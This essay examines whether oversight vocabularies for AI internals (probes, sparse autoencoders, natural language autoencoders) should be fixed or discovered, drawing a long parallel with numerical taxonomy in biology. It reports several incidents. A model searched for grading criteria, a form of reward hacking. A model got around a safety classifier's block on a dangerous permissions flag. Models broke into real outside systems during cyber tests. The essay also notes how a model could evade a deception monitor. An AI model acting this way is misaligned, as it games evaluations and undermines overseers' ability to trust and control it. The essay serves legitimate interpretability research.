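# Should oversight vocabularies for AI internals be fixed in advance or discovered from the model?

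## What is an oversight vocabulary, and what does it mean to fix or discover one?

An oversight vocabulary is the set of named categories a monitor uses to report what is happening inside an AI model. Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers and compute on those. People can't read these numbers directly, so they need them translated into words to tell whether a model is deceiving its user or suspects it is being tested. Developers can fix the vocabulary by choosing the words before they look at the model, or discover it by having an algorithm find recurring patterns in the numbers and then naming those patterns.

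A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview has elements of both. Anthropic described this model in an April 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. While working on a task, the model searched the file system for information about how the task would be scored, and it eventually found the grading criteria. Anthropic's staff learned of the episode because a pattern in the model's internal numbers, labeled "strategic manipulation", had risen unusually high during the search.

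An algorithm had found that pattern without any list of concepts to work from. Anthropic then listed concepts it wanted to monitor, including deception, distress, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness (signs that the model suspects a test) and reward hacking (getting the score without doing the job). An automated pipeline used contrasting pairs of texts to find patterns that matched the list, and investigators added others they had noticed in individual transcripts. The monitor flagged a sampled transcript if any pattern's highest value in it fell in the top one per cent of a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing a story with a character who acted it out. People read the most worrying of the rest. These reviewers saw the pattern labelled "strategic manipulation",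 and a different label, such as "looking for hidden information", would have made the same event sound much milder.

### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each list. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, which also carries thoughts in a form that is hard to decode.

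Trying to decode an activation by working out what each entry stands for mostly fails. Researchers found one neuron (a single entry in an activation) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe such mixtures as usual for neurons in language models.

Researchers therefore look for directions instead. They treat the activation as an arrow h in a space with D dimensions, one for each entry. A direction is another arrow, d, of length one. The dot product d·h, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, measures how far h extends along d. If d is the direction for Korean text, a large d·h suggests that the model is processing Korean text, even though no single neuron represents it.

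A space of D dimensions can hold only D directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to handle far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents them with directions that are not at right angles. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) states the hypothesis in this form and credits it to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

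Three directions in a flat plane, A, B and C, spaced 120 degrees apart, show how this can work. If only A is active, at strength 1, the reading along A is 1 and the readings along B and C are −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees), which a reader can ignore because they are negative. If A and B are both active, each reads 0.5 and C reads −1, so the readings are weaker but still identify the active directions. If all three are active, they cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are active at once. Thousands of dimensions have room for far more concepts, because an enormous number of directions can lie almost at right angles to one another.

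Activations are hard for an overseer to categorize because nothing in them marks where one category ends and the next begins. Any vocabulary depends on a choice among infinitely many directions.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier for one chosen concept. In its usual form it computes

score = w·h + b

where w is an arrow in activation space and b is a constant. To build a probe for deception, people collect texts that contain deception and texts that do not, label them, run the model on them and record the activations. Training then adjusts w and b until the score comes out high on the deceptive texts and low on the others. A common recipe, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and minimises a sum that has −log p for every positive example and −log(1 − p) for every negative one. A threshold on the score turns the probe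 into an alarm.

To build a probe, people first choose a concept and collect examples of it. Those examples become the concept's working definition, even if people had something else in mind. For instance, Anthropic built the emotion probes in the Mythos Preview card by contrasting activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions. The resulting directions respond to an emotion concept whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or someone in a story. A high "fear" score therefore doesn't show that the model itself is afraid, because the examples never singled out the model's own fear.

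A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no concept and no labels. It is a network that rewrites h as a list z of M numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds from z an approximation of the original, written ĥ. M can be larger than D. In one standard version, which Peng and colleagues set out, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity penalty, λ‖z‖₁, adds up the sizes of the entries in z and multiplies them by a weight λ that the researcher sets; a larger λ forces more of the entries to zero. Other versions drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest entries. Either way the copy is a weighted sum,

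ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + a constant

so every entry of z has a direction of its own. Those directions are the features, and whatever they fail to rebuild, h − ĥ, is the residual. The method relies on the same fact that kept the three arrows in the plane legible, namely that few concepts are active at any one time.

This objective does not take meaning into account, so the features have to be named in a separate step. There are too many for people to go through by hand, so researchers usually give a language model some texts on which a feature is high and some on which it is low, and ask what the texts with high values have in common. Peng and colleagues explain that researchers check the answer by having a language model mark texts for the proposed concept and measuring how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values.

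Human judgement shapes an SAE's settings as well as its labels, though it is harder to see in the settings. Researchers decide in advance which layer to read, which texts to train on, how large M should be and how heavily to penalize long descriptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers often treat how to decompose a network as a purely empirical question, while unexamined assumptions about what counts as a good explanation may be guiding their search. With an SAE, researchers assume that a good account of an activation is a short one, which may well be true but isn't something they discovered from the model.

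A label can also name the right subject but misdescribe the feature's role. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model is being sycophantic. Such a feature may mark a property of what the system is doing rather than a concept it is thinking about. Other features might correspond to whole propositions or to attitudes such as uncertainty.

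Anthropic met this difficulty in Mythos Preview. A safety classifier had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, so the model planned to leave the flag out and add a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as it wrote the comment. Anthropic also had an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in sentences, and its descriptions from around the time of the block presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, so the episode is better evidence that the labels are ambiguous than of what the model believed.

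### Four choices in one phrase

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for interpreting language models, divides the choice between fixed and discovered concepts into two questions: whether people specify the concepts in advance or extract them from activations, and whether the concepts are built in during the model's construction or extracted from a finished model. Its procedure labels extracted concepts in a separate, later step. Adding the question of timing gives four choices: where the categories come from, who names them, when the list becomes final, and whether training makes the model use them.

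In an SAE, a category and its name most clearly have different sources. The boundaries come from the activations, and the words come from people, or from a language model that learned its words from people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which explain activations in ordinary prose. An NLA isn't given a list of concepts, so in that sense its vocabulary is discovered. But its explanations are in human language from the start, and they take both their words and their ways of dividing things up from it.

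Whether a vocabulary is frozen is a separate question from whether it was written by hand or discovered. People can keep adding to a handwritten list, but a discovered dictionary is frozen once its SAE finishes training. The Mythos Preview monitor used a frozen dictionary with a watchlist that people could still add to.

One training design, the concept bottleneck, makes the model's output pass through a set of concept scores, so the chosen categories become part of how the model works. Anthropic, by contrast, never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. This restraint is sensible because a model rewarded for a low "deception" score might learn to represent deception along some other direction, and the score would then measure very little. But Anthropic did sometimes fix training problems it had found with the monitor, and each such fix lets the vocabulary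 indirectly shape the model a little.

| Design | Source of the categories | Source of the names | When the list closes | Does training make the model use them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of probes | People | People, in advance | Whenever people stop adding probes | No |
| SAE monitor in Mythos Preview | An algorithm, with people selecting | Added afterwards | Dictionary after SAE training; watchlist stays open | Not directly |
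| Concept bottleneck | People, or a language model's proposals | Given in advance | Before the model's training | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | The wording of the explanations | Arrive with the categories | There is no list to close | No |

### What overseers need

Which choices are good depends on what the vocabulary is for. The simplest use is detecting dangers that people can already name. Covering the unexpected is harder. Peng and colleagues separate tasks in which the concept is an input (does this text mention dogs?) from tasks in which it is an output (which concepts predict the clicks on a headline?), and they argue that SAEs are most useful for the latter. They note that a concept can be familiar while its relevance is unknown. A researcher may understand surprise, for example, without knowing that it drove the clicks. An overseer's list can likewise omit a familiar concept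 because nobody thought to include it. It can also miss something in the model that people have no word for, and brainstorming can't fix that kind of gap.

Free text is the easiest vocabulary to read, but the explanations can include things that are made up. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. It did so explicitly in 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) NLA explanations of its activations contained a signal that the environment was real, which nothing in the surrounding text accounted for. Another tool, the template lens, gives only scores for single words. Its scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly raised, at 11.6% of positions in the sentences about a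 simulation compared with 8.2% in a matched control. NLAs sometimes invent details, which the word scores can't do, but a three-point rise in these words is hard to interpret. Anthropic called the results inconclusive on their own and weakly suggestive of a gap between the model's statements and its internal state.

Overseers also want to compare models over time, for example to tell whether this year's model is more deceptive than last year's. A probe's w and an SAE's features belong to one model's activation space, so the raw directions do not automatically carry over to the next model, though the recipe for finding them can. Anthropic applied emotion probes to several models as they faced 450 questions about their own circumstances, such as shutdown and lack of memory. Most of the models had roughly the same sadness and joy readings as when a user was in distress, but Mythos Preview's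 readings were less negative than when a user was in distress. Even with the same emotion words throughout, this could have meant that Mythos Preview represented users' distress more negatively than other models did, rather than its own circumstances less negatively. Anthropic favoured the second explanation only after a further comparison with a set of high-effort tasks.

Finally, accountability requires that people who did not build the monitor can find out what a category meant and why it set off an alarm. In another training episode, a bug had left Mythos Preview without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model considered this. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as moral ones. That worry depends heavily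 on the label, and it would lose much of its support if the feature actually tracks apologetic language. The card prints the feature's name alongside the texts that most strongly activate it, so an outsider can at least begin to check the label. The labelled examples behind a probe can serve the same purpose.

### Why biological classification bears on this

People can easily justify a short list they wrote themselves, but it is poor at catching surprises. A dictionary with millions of entries has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Biologists had a long, similar argument in systematics, the study of the diversity of organisms and their relationships. Systematists compare characters, traits such as wing shape or the number of teeth, and use them to build taxa, named groups such as a species or a genus. The characters alone don't determine which of them should count or how the groups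 should be formed. Biologists fought over these questions so heatedly from the 1960s to the 1980s that the period is known as the "Systematist Wars".

Evolutionary taxonomists, the best known being Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson, used expert judgement to weigh characters in light of how a group had probably evolved. Numerical taxonomists, or pheneticists, computed overall similarity from many equally weighted characters and kept evolutionary assumptions out of the classification. Cladists, following the entomologist Willi Hennig, grouped organisms by common ancestry, which they inferred from shared derived characters.

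These disputes bear on oversight vocabularies because the schools disagreed about how much a classification should depend on what experts already believe, and about what makes one classification better than another that fits the same data. Both questions also apply to SAEs, and biologists have had decades longer to see how different answers work out.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, compared the two fields in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a note that Olah called speculative and wrote as a lay person in biology. Olah wrote that people who look inside neural networks resemble early anatomists at their first dissections, and that looking at several networks gives "a flavor of taxonomy and comparative anatomy". The same features form repeatedly in different networks, which Olah likened to convergent evolution. Larger vision models sometimes split a feature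 that smaller ones have whole, a little like the branching of a phylogenetic tree, though Olah thought that none of the available analogies quite fit. The note does not discuss the quarrel between the schools, so the parallel with that quarrel extends Olah's idea and is not Olah's own claim.

The parallel also has limits. A cladist's grouping of organisms can be right or wrong about their actual ancestry, but two models trained separately from scratch have no common ancestor in that sense. Developers can also change a model by training it on the categories they use to monitor it, whereas reclassifying a beetle does not change the beetle.

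## Can a classification be drawn from the data alone? What numerical taxonomy tried

Numerical taxonomy, the school that classified organisms by computed similarity, began when five researchers in three separate groups published papers proposing much the same method between June 1957 and July 1958. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, finds a common concern behind the proposals: the outsiders among the researchers wanted to use classifications without having to trust the personal methods of the experts who made them.

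### Leaving evolution out

Peter Sneath, a medical researcher in London, studied *Chromobacterium*, a genus of soil and water bacteria that occasionally infects people. His 38 strains fell into two broad groups, and he wanted to know whether these were two species. The taxonomic literature was little help, because bacteriologists gave some traits more importance than others without clear reasons. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Sneath (1986) recalls concluding that all attributes should have equal weight, because an attribute only seems important when many others go along with it. A backbone, for example, seems important because animals with backbones also have skulls, spinal cords and many other traits in common. If a taxonomist counts each of these traits once, together they already have a large influence on the result, so there is no need to give backbones extra weight.

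A. J. Cain had studied at Oxford how a land snail varied from place to place. Few fossils of the snail were available, and Cain came to distrust evolutionary classifications based on so little evidence. G. A. Harrison, an anthropologist who took one of Cain's courses, had a similar problem with fossil human skulls from Mount Carmel, because anthropologists had no defensible way to tell which measurements were significant for evolution. The two decided to accept any character that was not necessarily tied to another, and to count them all equally. Cain coined the word "phenetic" for judgements of resemblance that leave ancestry aside.

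Robert Sokal came to numerical taxonomy through a bet. According to a memoir of Sokal published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he rashly suggested at a lunchtime seminar in the University of Kansas entomology department that statistics could classify insects more reliably than the department's taxonomists could. Charles Michener, an authority on bees, accepted the challenge and supplied data on 122 characters. Sterner puts the number of bee species at 98, though other accounts give 97. Sokal had to compare about 4,700 pairs of species using only tabulating machines and mechanical calculators.

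The result was a slight improvement on Michener's own classification. Michener accepted it, and the two wrote in 1957 that such methods "can be used to remove some of the subjective bias from taxonomy". According to Sterner, they took a couple of years to realise that the study had measured only similarity, not evolutionary history. The study was also a weak test of classification without experts, because Michener, himself an expert, supplied the characters to be measured and helped judge the resulting groups.

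Pheneticists also left evolution out because they wanted to avoid circular reasoning. If taxonomists infer a group's history from its classification and then adjust the classification to fit that history, they may only be confirming their first guess. The cladist Willi Hennig accepted this circularity, which he called "reciprocal illumination". He would check a proposed family tree against anatomy or geography, correct one in the light of the other, and check again. Sokal and Sneath thought taxonomists had to classify by similarity first, because only a finished classification could support conclusions about evolution.

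### The procedure, step by step

Sokal and Sneath began working together and published *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* in 1963. They meant the book to apply to every kind of organism and added that many methods of classification, including theirs, would work equally well on "concepts and entities other than organisms".

George Gaylord Simpson had listed the steps of taxonomic work two years earlier and admitted that taxonomists overlap them, jump ahead and backtrack. Sokal and Sneath instead required each step to use only the output of the step before it, and a taxonomist who disliked the result had to start again with different specimens, characters or algorithms.

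The taxonomist begins by choosing specimens. Sokal and Sneath called the things to be classified "operational taxonomic units". These could be individuals, species or genera, so that taxonomists did not have to decide what a species is before starting.

The book defines a unit character as a character that has two or more states and cannot be logically subdivided further within the study at hand. Wing colour might be one unit character when examined by eye but several under a microscope.

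The taxonomist then codes the characters as numbers, most simply 1 for present and 0 for absent. This produces a table, the character matrix, which has a row for each unit and a column for each character, with every column given the same weight.

The taxonomist uses the matrix to calculate a similarity coefficient for every pair of units, and an algorithm uses the coefficients to group the units. One common rule, average linkage, joins the two most similar units first. It then treats them as a single group, whose similarity to any other unit is the average of its members' similarities to that unit, and repeats until everything is joined. The result is a branching diagram called a dendrogram. The last two steps are to extract the traits that best distinguish the groups and to use them to identify new specimens.

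Sokal and Sneath justified equal weighting with two hypotheses about genetics. The nexus hypothesis is that most genes affect more than one trait and most traits depend on more than one gene. The nonspecificity hypothesis is that no large class of genes affects only one part of the body or one kind of trait. If both are true, a taxonomist can learn roughly as much about the genome from a trait of the leg as from a trait of the head, and any large collection of traits is a fair sample of the whole.

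Similarity then becomes something to estimate, as a pollster estimates support for a candidate:

similarity = matching characters / characters compared

Sokal and Sneath expected this fraction to settle down as the number of characters grew, which they called the matches asymptote hypothesis. If the true proportion of matches is p and the taxonomist draws N characters independently and at random, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.7 and the bee study's 122 characters, it is about 0.04, and halving it takes four times as many characters. Sokal and Sneath reckoned that a hundred characters might reflect no more than 15 per cent of the genome, but that would not matter if the characters were a fair sample. If they were not, more characters of the same kind would not help. A thousand wing measurements, for example, would give a very precise estimate of how similar the wings are but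 could still misjudge how similar the whole insects are.

### Three organisms, two classifications

A small made-up example shows how much the choice of coefficient matters. Three organisms have the following codes for eight characters:

A = 11100000

B = 10000000

C = 11111100

The simple matching coefficient counts both shared presences and shared absences as agreement. If a is the number of characters that both organisms have, b the number that only the first has, c the number that only the second has, and d the number that neither has, the coefficient is (a + d)/(a + b + c + d). The Jaccard coefficient, a/(a + b + c), ignores shared absences.

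| Pair | Both have it | Only one has it | Neither has it | Simple matching | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.17 |

With simple matching, average linkage joins A to B at 0.75 and adds C at 0.5, the average of 0.625 and 0.375. With Jaccard, it joins A to C at 0.5 and adds B at 0.25. The two coefficients produce different trees from the same table, though both weight every character equally.

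Either coefficient can be reasonable. A whale and an earthworm both lack feathers, but that is a poor reason to group them. When two strains of bacteria both fail to grow on a certain sugar, however, that shared test result may be informative. The matrix records both kinds of absence as zeros, so a taxonomist needs to know more than the matrix contains to choose between the coefficients.

How the characters are coded can also change the answer. If the taxonomist records "wingless" where the table had "winged", and reverses the other seven characters in the same way, every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1. Simple matching gives the same values as before. The Jaccard coefficient rises to 5/7, or 0.71, for A and B and falls to 2/5, or 0.40, for A and C, so A is now closer to B than to C.

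Taxonomists also choose how many characters to count. Suppose the fourth, fifth and sixth characters all describe one organ, which C has and the others lack, and a second taxonomist counts the organ once. Six characters remain. Simple matching now gives 4/6 for A and B and 5/6 for A and C, which reverses the earlier result. Equal weighting applies to columns, so an organ described in three columns has three times the weight of an organ described in one. Sokal and Sneath's definition of a unit character was meant to prevent this, but it depends on what taxonomists can observe and how finely they describe it.

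### Do different characters give the same groups?

Under the nonspecificity hypothesis, any large set of characters is a fair sample of the genome. A mosquito larva has the same genome as the adult it grows into, though the two look nothing alike, so classifying mosquito species by their larvae should give the same result as classifying them by their adults. F. James Rohlf, Sokal's student, tested this in the genus *Aedes* and reported in *Congruence of Larval and Adult Classifications in Aedes* (1963) that the two classifications agreed only in part. This counts against the hypothesis, because adding more larval characters would only make the classification of larvae more precise.

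Sokal and Rohlf (1970) also tested the effect of changing the observer, in *The Intelligent Ignoramus, an Experiment in Numerical Taxonomy*. They asked two technicians with no training in taxonomy to describe 25 species of bees independently, giving each technician six specimens of every species, three of each sex. They then ran the standard calculations on the descriptions and compared the results with those from the original bee data. The genera were much less distinct in the technicians' data. Pooling the two technicians' characters gave much better agreement with the original than either set did alone, as expected under the matches asymptote hypothesis.

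The study covered 234 characters, including Michener's, and no two were exact duplicates. The observers examined the same structures but described them differently. Between 18 and 40 per cent of the characters varied independently of all the others, and Sokal and Rohlf suspected that many of these were noise. One technician recorded nothing that strongly reflected three of the 17 underlying dimensions of variation, and the expert data missed one. Sokal and Rohlf concluded that untrained people could produce acceptable classifications if they recorded enough characters, and they hoped that machines would eventually collect the data. But they measured success by agreement with an expert's data, and somebody had sorted the bees by species and sex before the technicians saw them.

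Later tests compared methods as well as characters. In 1978 the cladist Mary Mickevich applied eight methods to nine data sets to see which gave the most consistent classifications when the characters changed, for example from larval to adult or from anatomy to proteins. Cladistic methods did best. Rohlf and Sokal questioned the design, Mickevich published new results with modified methods in 1980, and critics then reanalysed the data. It is hard to say which method is most consistent, because researchers have to choose how to measure agreement between two trees. Researchers who train several SAEs on one model and compare the dictionaries face the same difficulty.

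A method can also give stable results that are wrong. To check methods against a known answer, taxonomists used the Caminalcules, imaginary animals that Sokal's colleague Joseph Camin had drawn along with their complete evolutionary history. Sokal's *A Phylogenetic Analysis of the Caminalcules* (1983) used them to examine the dispute between phenetic and cladistic classification. A known family tree can show which method recovers ancestry best, but it can't show that a classification should record ancestry, and most numerical taxonomists had never claimed that their groups were branches of the evolutionary tree.

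### Hull's objection and the periodic table

The philosopher David Hull reviewed the rival schools in *Contemporary Systematic Philosophies* (1970). Pheneticists wanted to leave evolution out until they had a classification. Hull argued that nobody could begin that way, because the sequence "look, see, code, cluster" already contains theory.

Taxonomists have to decide what counts as one organism, since a Portuguese man o' war looks like a single animal but zoologists count it as a colony of many. To enter a bat's wing and a human arm in the same column of a matrix, a taxonomist must first decide that they are the same part, which is a judgement of homology and needs its own tests. Coding requires deciding which differences are variations of one character. Clustering requires choosing a coefficient, and the three organisms above show how much the result can depend on that choice.

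Hull also thought that a classification made without theory would be of little use to theory afterwards. On this view the two have to be developed together. A rough classification suggests regularities, a theory explains some of them, and the explanation shows which traits the next classification should use.

Hull's example was the periodic table. In the 1860s chemists arranged the elements by atomic weight and noticed that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals. Dmitri Mendeleev trusted this pattern enough to put tellurium before iodine, although tellurium is heavier. Physicists later found that an element's place depends on its atomic number, the number of protons in its nucleus, which explained why Mendeleev had been right to override the weights. Weight can also mislead because some argon and potassium atoms weigh almost exactly the same, even though argon is an inert gas and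 potassium is a metal that reacts violently with water.

Mendeleev's table was a good classification made decades before anyone knew about protons or had a theory to explain it, so pheneticists could claim it as partial support. But Mendeleev did not weight all properties equally. He already believed in a periodic law and had a hypothesis about which properties mattered, so he ranked chemical behaviour above atomic weight when the two conflicted.

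Drawing on the practice of taxonomy, Ernst Mayr argued that characters differ in how much they reveal about relationships, and that giving them all the same weight is itself a weighting decision. He also stressed that members of one species can look very different. Linnaeus gave male and female mallards separate species names because the drake has a green head and the duck is brown. Similarity alone would support that mistake, which naturalists corrected because they knew which birds bred together. A pheneticist can avoid the problem by comparing males with males and females with females, as Sokal and Rohlf did with their bees, but this uses biological knowledge that is not in the matrix.

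The Australian botanist Lawrence Johnson attacked the idea of a best classification in his 1968 paper *Rainbow's End*. The paper argued that taxonomists can defend many choices of characters, coefficients and clustering rules, and that there is no neutral standard by which one combination is optimal. A computer will accurately carry out whichever combination it is given.

Some statisticians were also uneasy. In *A Review of Classification*, Cormack criticised a growing tendency to treat numerical taxonomy as "a satisfactory alternative to clear thinking". Cormack also distinguished finding groups from dividing up a continuous range, and quoted a comparison with villages. Two villages with empty land between them are clearly separate, but where one runs into the other, the boundary seems artificial. A clustering algorithm will draw a boundary in both cases, so someone has to check whether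 the data contain a gap.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, put the problem in mathematical terms in the 1960s. He asked what happens if every property counts equally and similarity is the number of properties two things share.

If a property is just a list of the objects that have it, there are 2ⁿ possible properties for n objects, because each object is either on the list or off it. Every pair of objects shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of these properties, because both members must be on the list while each of the other n − 2 objects can be on or off.

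With two ordinary ducklings and an ugly one, there are eight possible properties, one for each subset of the three. The ordinary ducklings share two of them, one that belongs to just those two and one that belongs to all three. The ugly duckling also shares two with each of the others. If every property counts equally, all pairs of objects are equally similar, so similarity gives no basis for clustering them.

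A taxonomist who leaves out any of these properties has given it a weight of zero, so some weighting has taken place before the equal weighting starts. This holds even though most of the properties are silly and no taxonomist would record a character such as "is either the first duckling or the ugly one."

Allowing only simple properties does not help, because which properties are simple depends on the vocabulary. Suppose one bird is white and large, a second is white and small, and a third is dark and small. If the characters are "white" and "large", the second and third birds agree on one character of two, and the first and third agree on none. Now replace "large" with "matched", which is true of a bird that is either both white and large or neither. The first and third birds are matched and the second is not, so the first and third now agree on one character of two, and the second and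 third agree on none. "Matched" sounds contrived, but someone who had grown up with it could define "large" in the same way, as true of a bird that is either both white and matched or neither. Both vocabularies describe the birds completely, so we can't choose between them from the data alone.

Watanabe's theorem applies equally to SAEs, though this extends his argument to a method that did not yet exist. Without the sparsity penalty, or some other reason to favour certain descriptions, there would be no basis for choosing one set of features over another. The penalty assumes that short descriptions suit language models, and this assumption therefore needs evidence, just as Sokal and Sneath's claims about genes did.

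SAE researchers have one advantage over Sokal. Once they have chosen a layer and a set of texts, they can record every number in the activations, whereas Michener had to choose which traits of a bee to record.

### The replies, and what survived

Pheneticists could answer much of this criticism. They had excluded evolutionary theory from the first pass through the data, which is much narrower than excluding all theory. They insisted on equal weights only for that pass, and their case for doing so relied on genetics. They also accepted some objections. Sneath acknowledges that the early work had "glossed over" homology, and his second book with Sokal, published in 1973, discussed it in detail.

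They also had a reply to the ugly duckling argument, based on an idea Sneath took from the botanist J. S. L. Gilmour. Gilmour called a classification natural if it drew on all the attributes of its objects and so served a wide range of purposes, and artificial if it drew on a few attributes for a narrow purpose. Sokal and Sneath judged a classification by how many true statements it supports about its groups. "Mammal" is a good category because we can predict a great deal about an animal from knowing it is a mammal, whereas we can predict nothing from knowing that something is "either the first duckling or the ugly one". This gives taxonomists a reason to prefer some properties without mentioning evolution, but they still have to decide which predictions to count, and Sterner finds this part of the programme vague.

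An oversight vocabulary would be artificial by Gilmour's standard, because it serves a narrow purpose. An overseer cares far more about a feature for deception than about one for Korean text, even if the Korean feature accounts for more of the model's activity. A dictionary that describes activations well in general could still divide them badly for oversight. The pheneticists' best argument for equal treatment is that it serves everyone's purposes, and that argument is weaker when only one purpose matters.

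As a method, numerical taxonomy did best among microbiologists, who had few fossils to work with and needed to identify strains quickly. Sterner reports that microbiologists valued it highly, botanists valued it moderately, and zoologists used it only occasionally. In 1986 Sneath described computer identification as an intensely practical field in microbiology and increasingly the norm in diagnostic instruments. A hospital laboratory can use an agreed set of tests to find which known species a sample most resembles, without knowing how the species evolved.

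Zoologists rejected much of the theory behind numerical taxonomy but kept its basic procedure. Cladists also start from a character matrix and end with a branching diagram, and they argued with pheneticists mainly about how to get from one to the other. Sterner and Lidgard (2014) explain in *The normative structure of mathematization in systematic biology* that the matrix and the algorithm let anyone repeat a classification without being an expert on the organisms, and trace a difference between two results to a difference in the data or the procedure. Mayr's reforms of the 1940s had also given taxonomists explicit guidance, but a person still had to interpret the geographical patterns that separated a species from a subspecies.

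Sterner and Lidgard argue that a fixed calculation is repeatable but leaves no room to discuss difficulties as they arise, so people have to discuss them before it starts or after it ends. Most of the difficult decisions concern the characters, but theorists have concentrated on turning the character matrix into a tree. Sterner cites an estimate by the systematist Brent Mishler that systematists spend 95 per cent of their time gathering and analysing character data and less than 5 per cent producing the tree. The National Academy of Sciences memoir concedes that the anatomical characters of the period were mostly "arbitrarily defined". Sokal and Sneath argued that such characters could be treated as a fair sample of the organism. Their argument failed, and Sterner sees no clear replacement, although systematists still rely on large numbers of characters.

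## Does unsupervised discovery recover one stable vocabulary from a model?

SAE researchers don't have to sample characters as Sokal and Sneath did, yet two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn quite different features. Training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed, and adjusts them to reduce the error. If the activations had only one good set of categories, the starting numbers should hardly matter.

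### Same activations, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order and differed only in their random seed. An algorithm then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize the average similarity within pairs.

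An SAE has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activation. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30 per cent.

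Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs they trained. Unmatched features tended to have worse labels, but some were clear, so a single run can miss a category that people would easily understand. In a comparison of two SAEs, one unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

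These results were surprising because *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had found that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and an older SAE design.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. Roughly half the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs) and a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 per cent). These figures suggest much greater stability than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and tests for a match. The choice of matching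 rule affects how stable a dictionary appears, just as the choice of similarity coefficient changed Sokal's groups.

The unstable features on GPT-2 were also less important. They were active less often, and their labels more often described word fragments or punctuation. Deleting stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The instability is therefore less of a problem for a general description of GPT-2 than for oversight, because an overseer may care most about something the model does rarely.

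With longer training, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### How size and sparsity redraw the categories

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether an SAE of the right size would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, leaves nothing out and contains nothing that can be broken down further. They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

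Inserting features from the next larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error tested whether the smaller one had left anything out. Some features reduced the error, so they must have carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Other features increased the error because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained.

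A larger dictionary can also split or merge the features of a smaller one. A feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. As an example of merging, suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE with one feature for each colour and each shape can describe a blue square with two of its six features, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features can have one for every combination and describe the blue square with "blue square" alone. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations because fewer features are active at once, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

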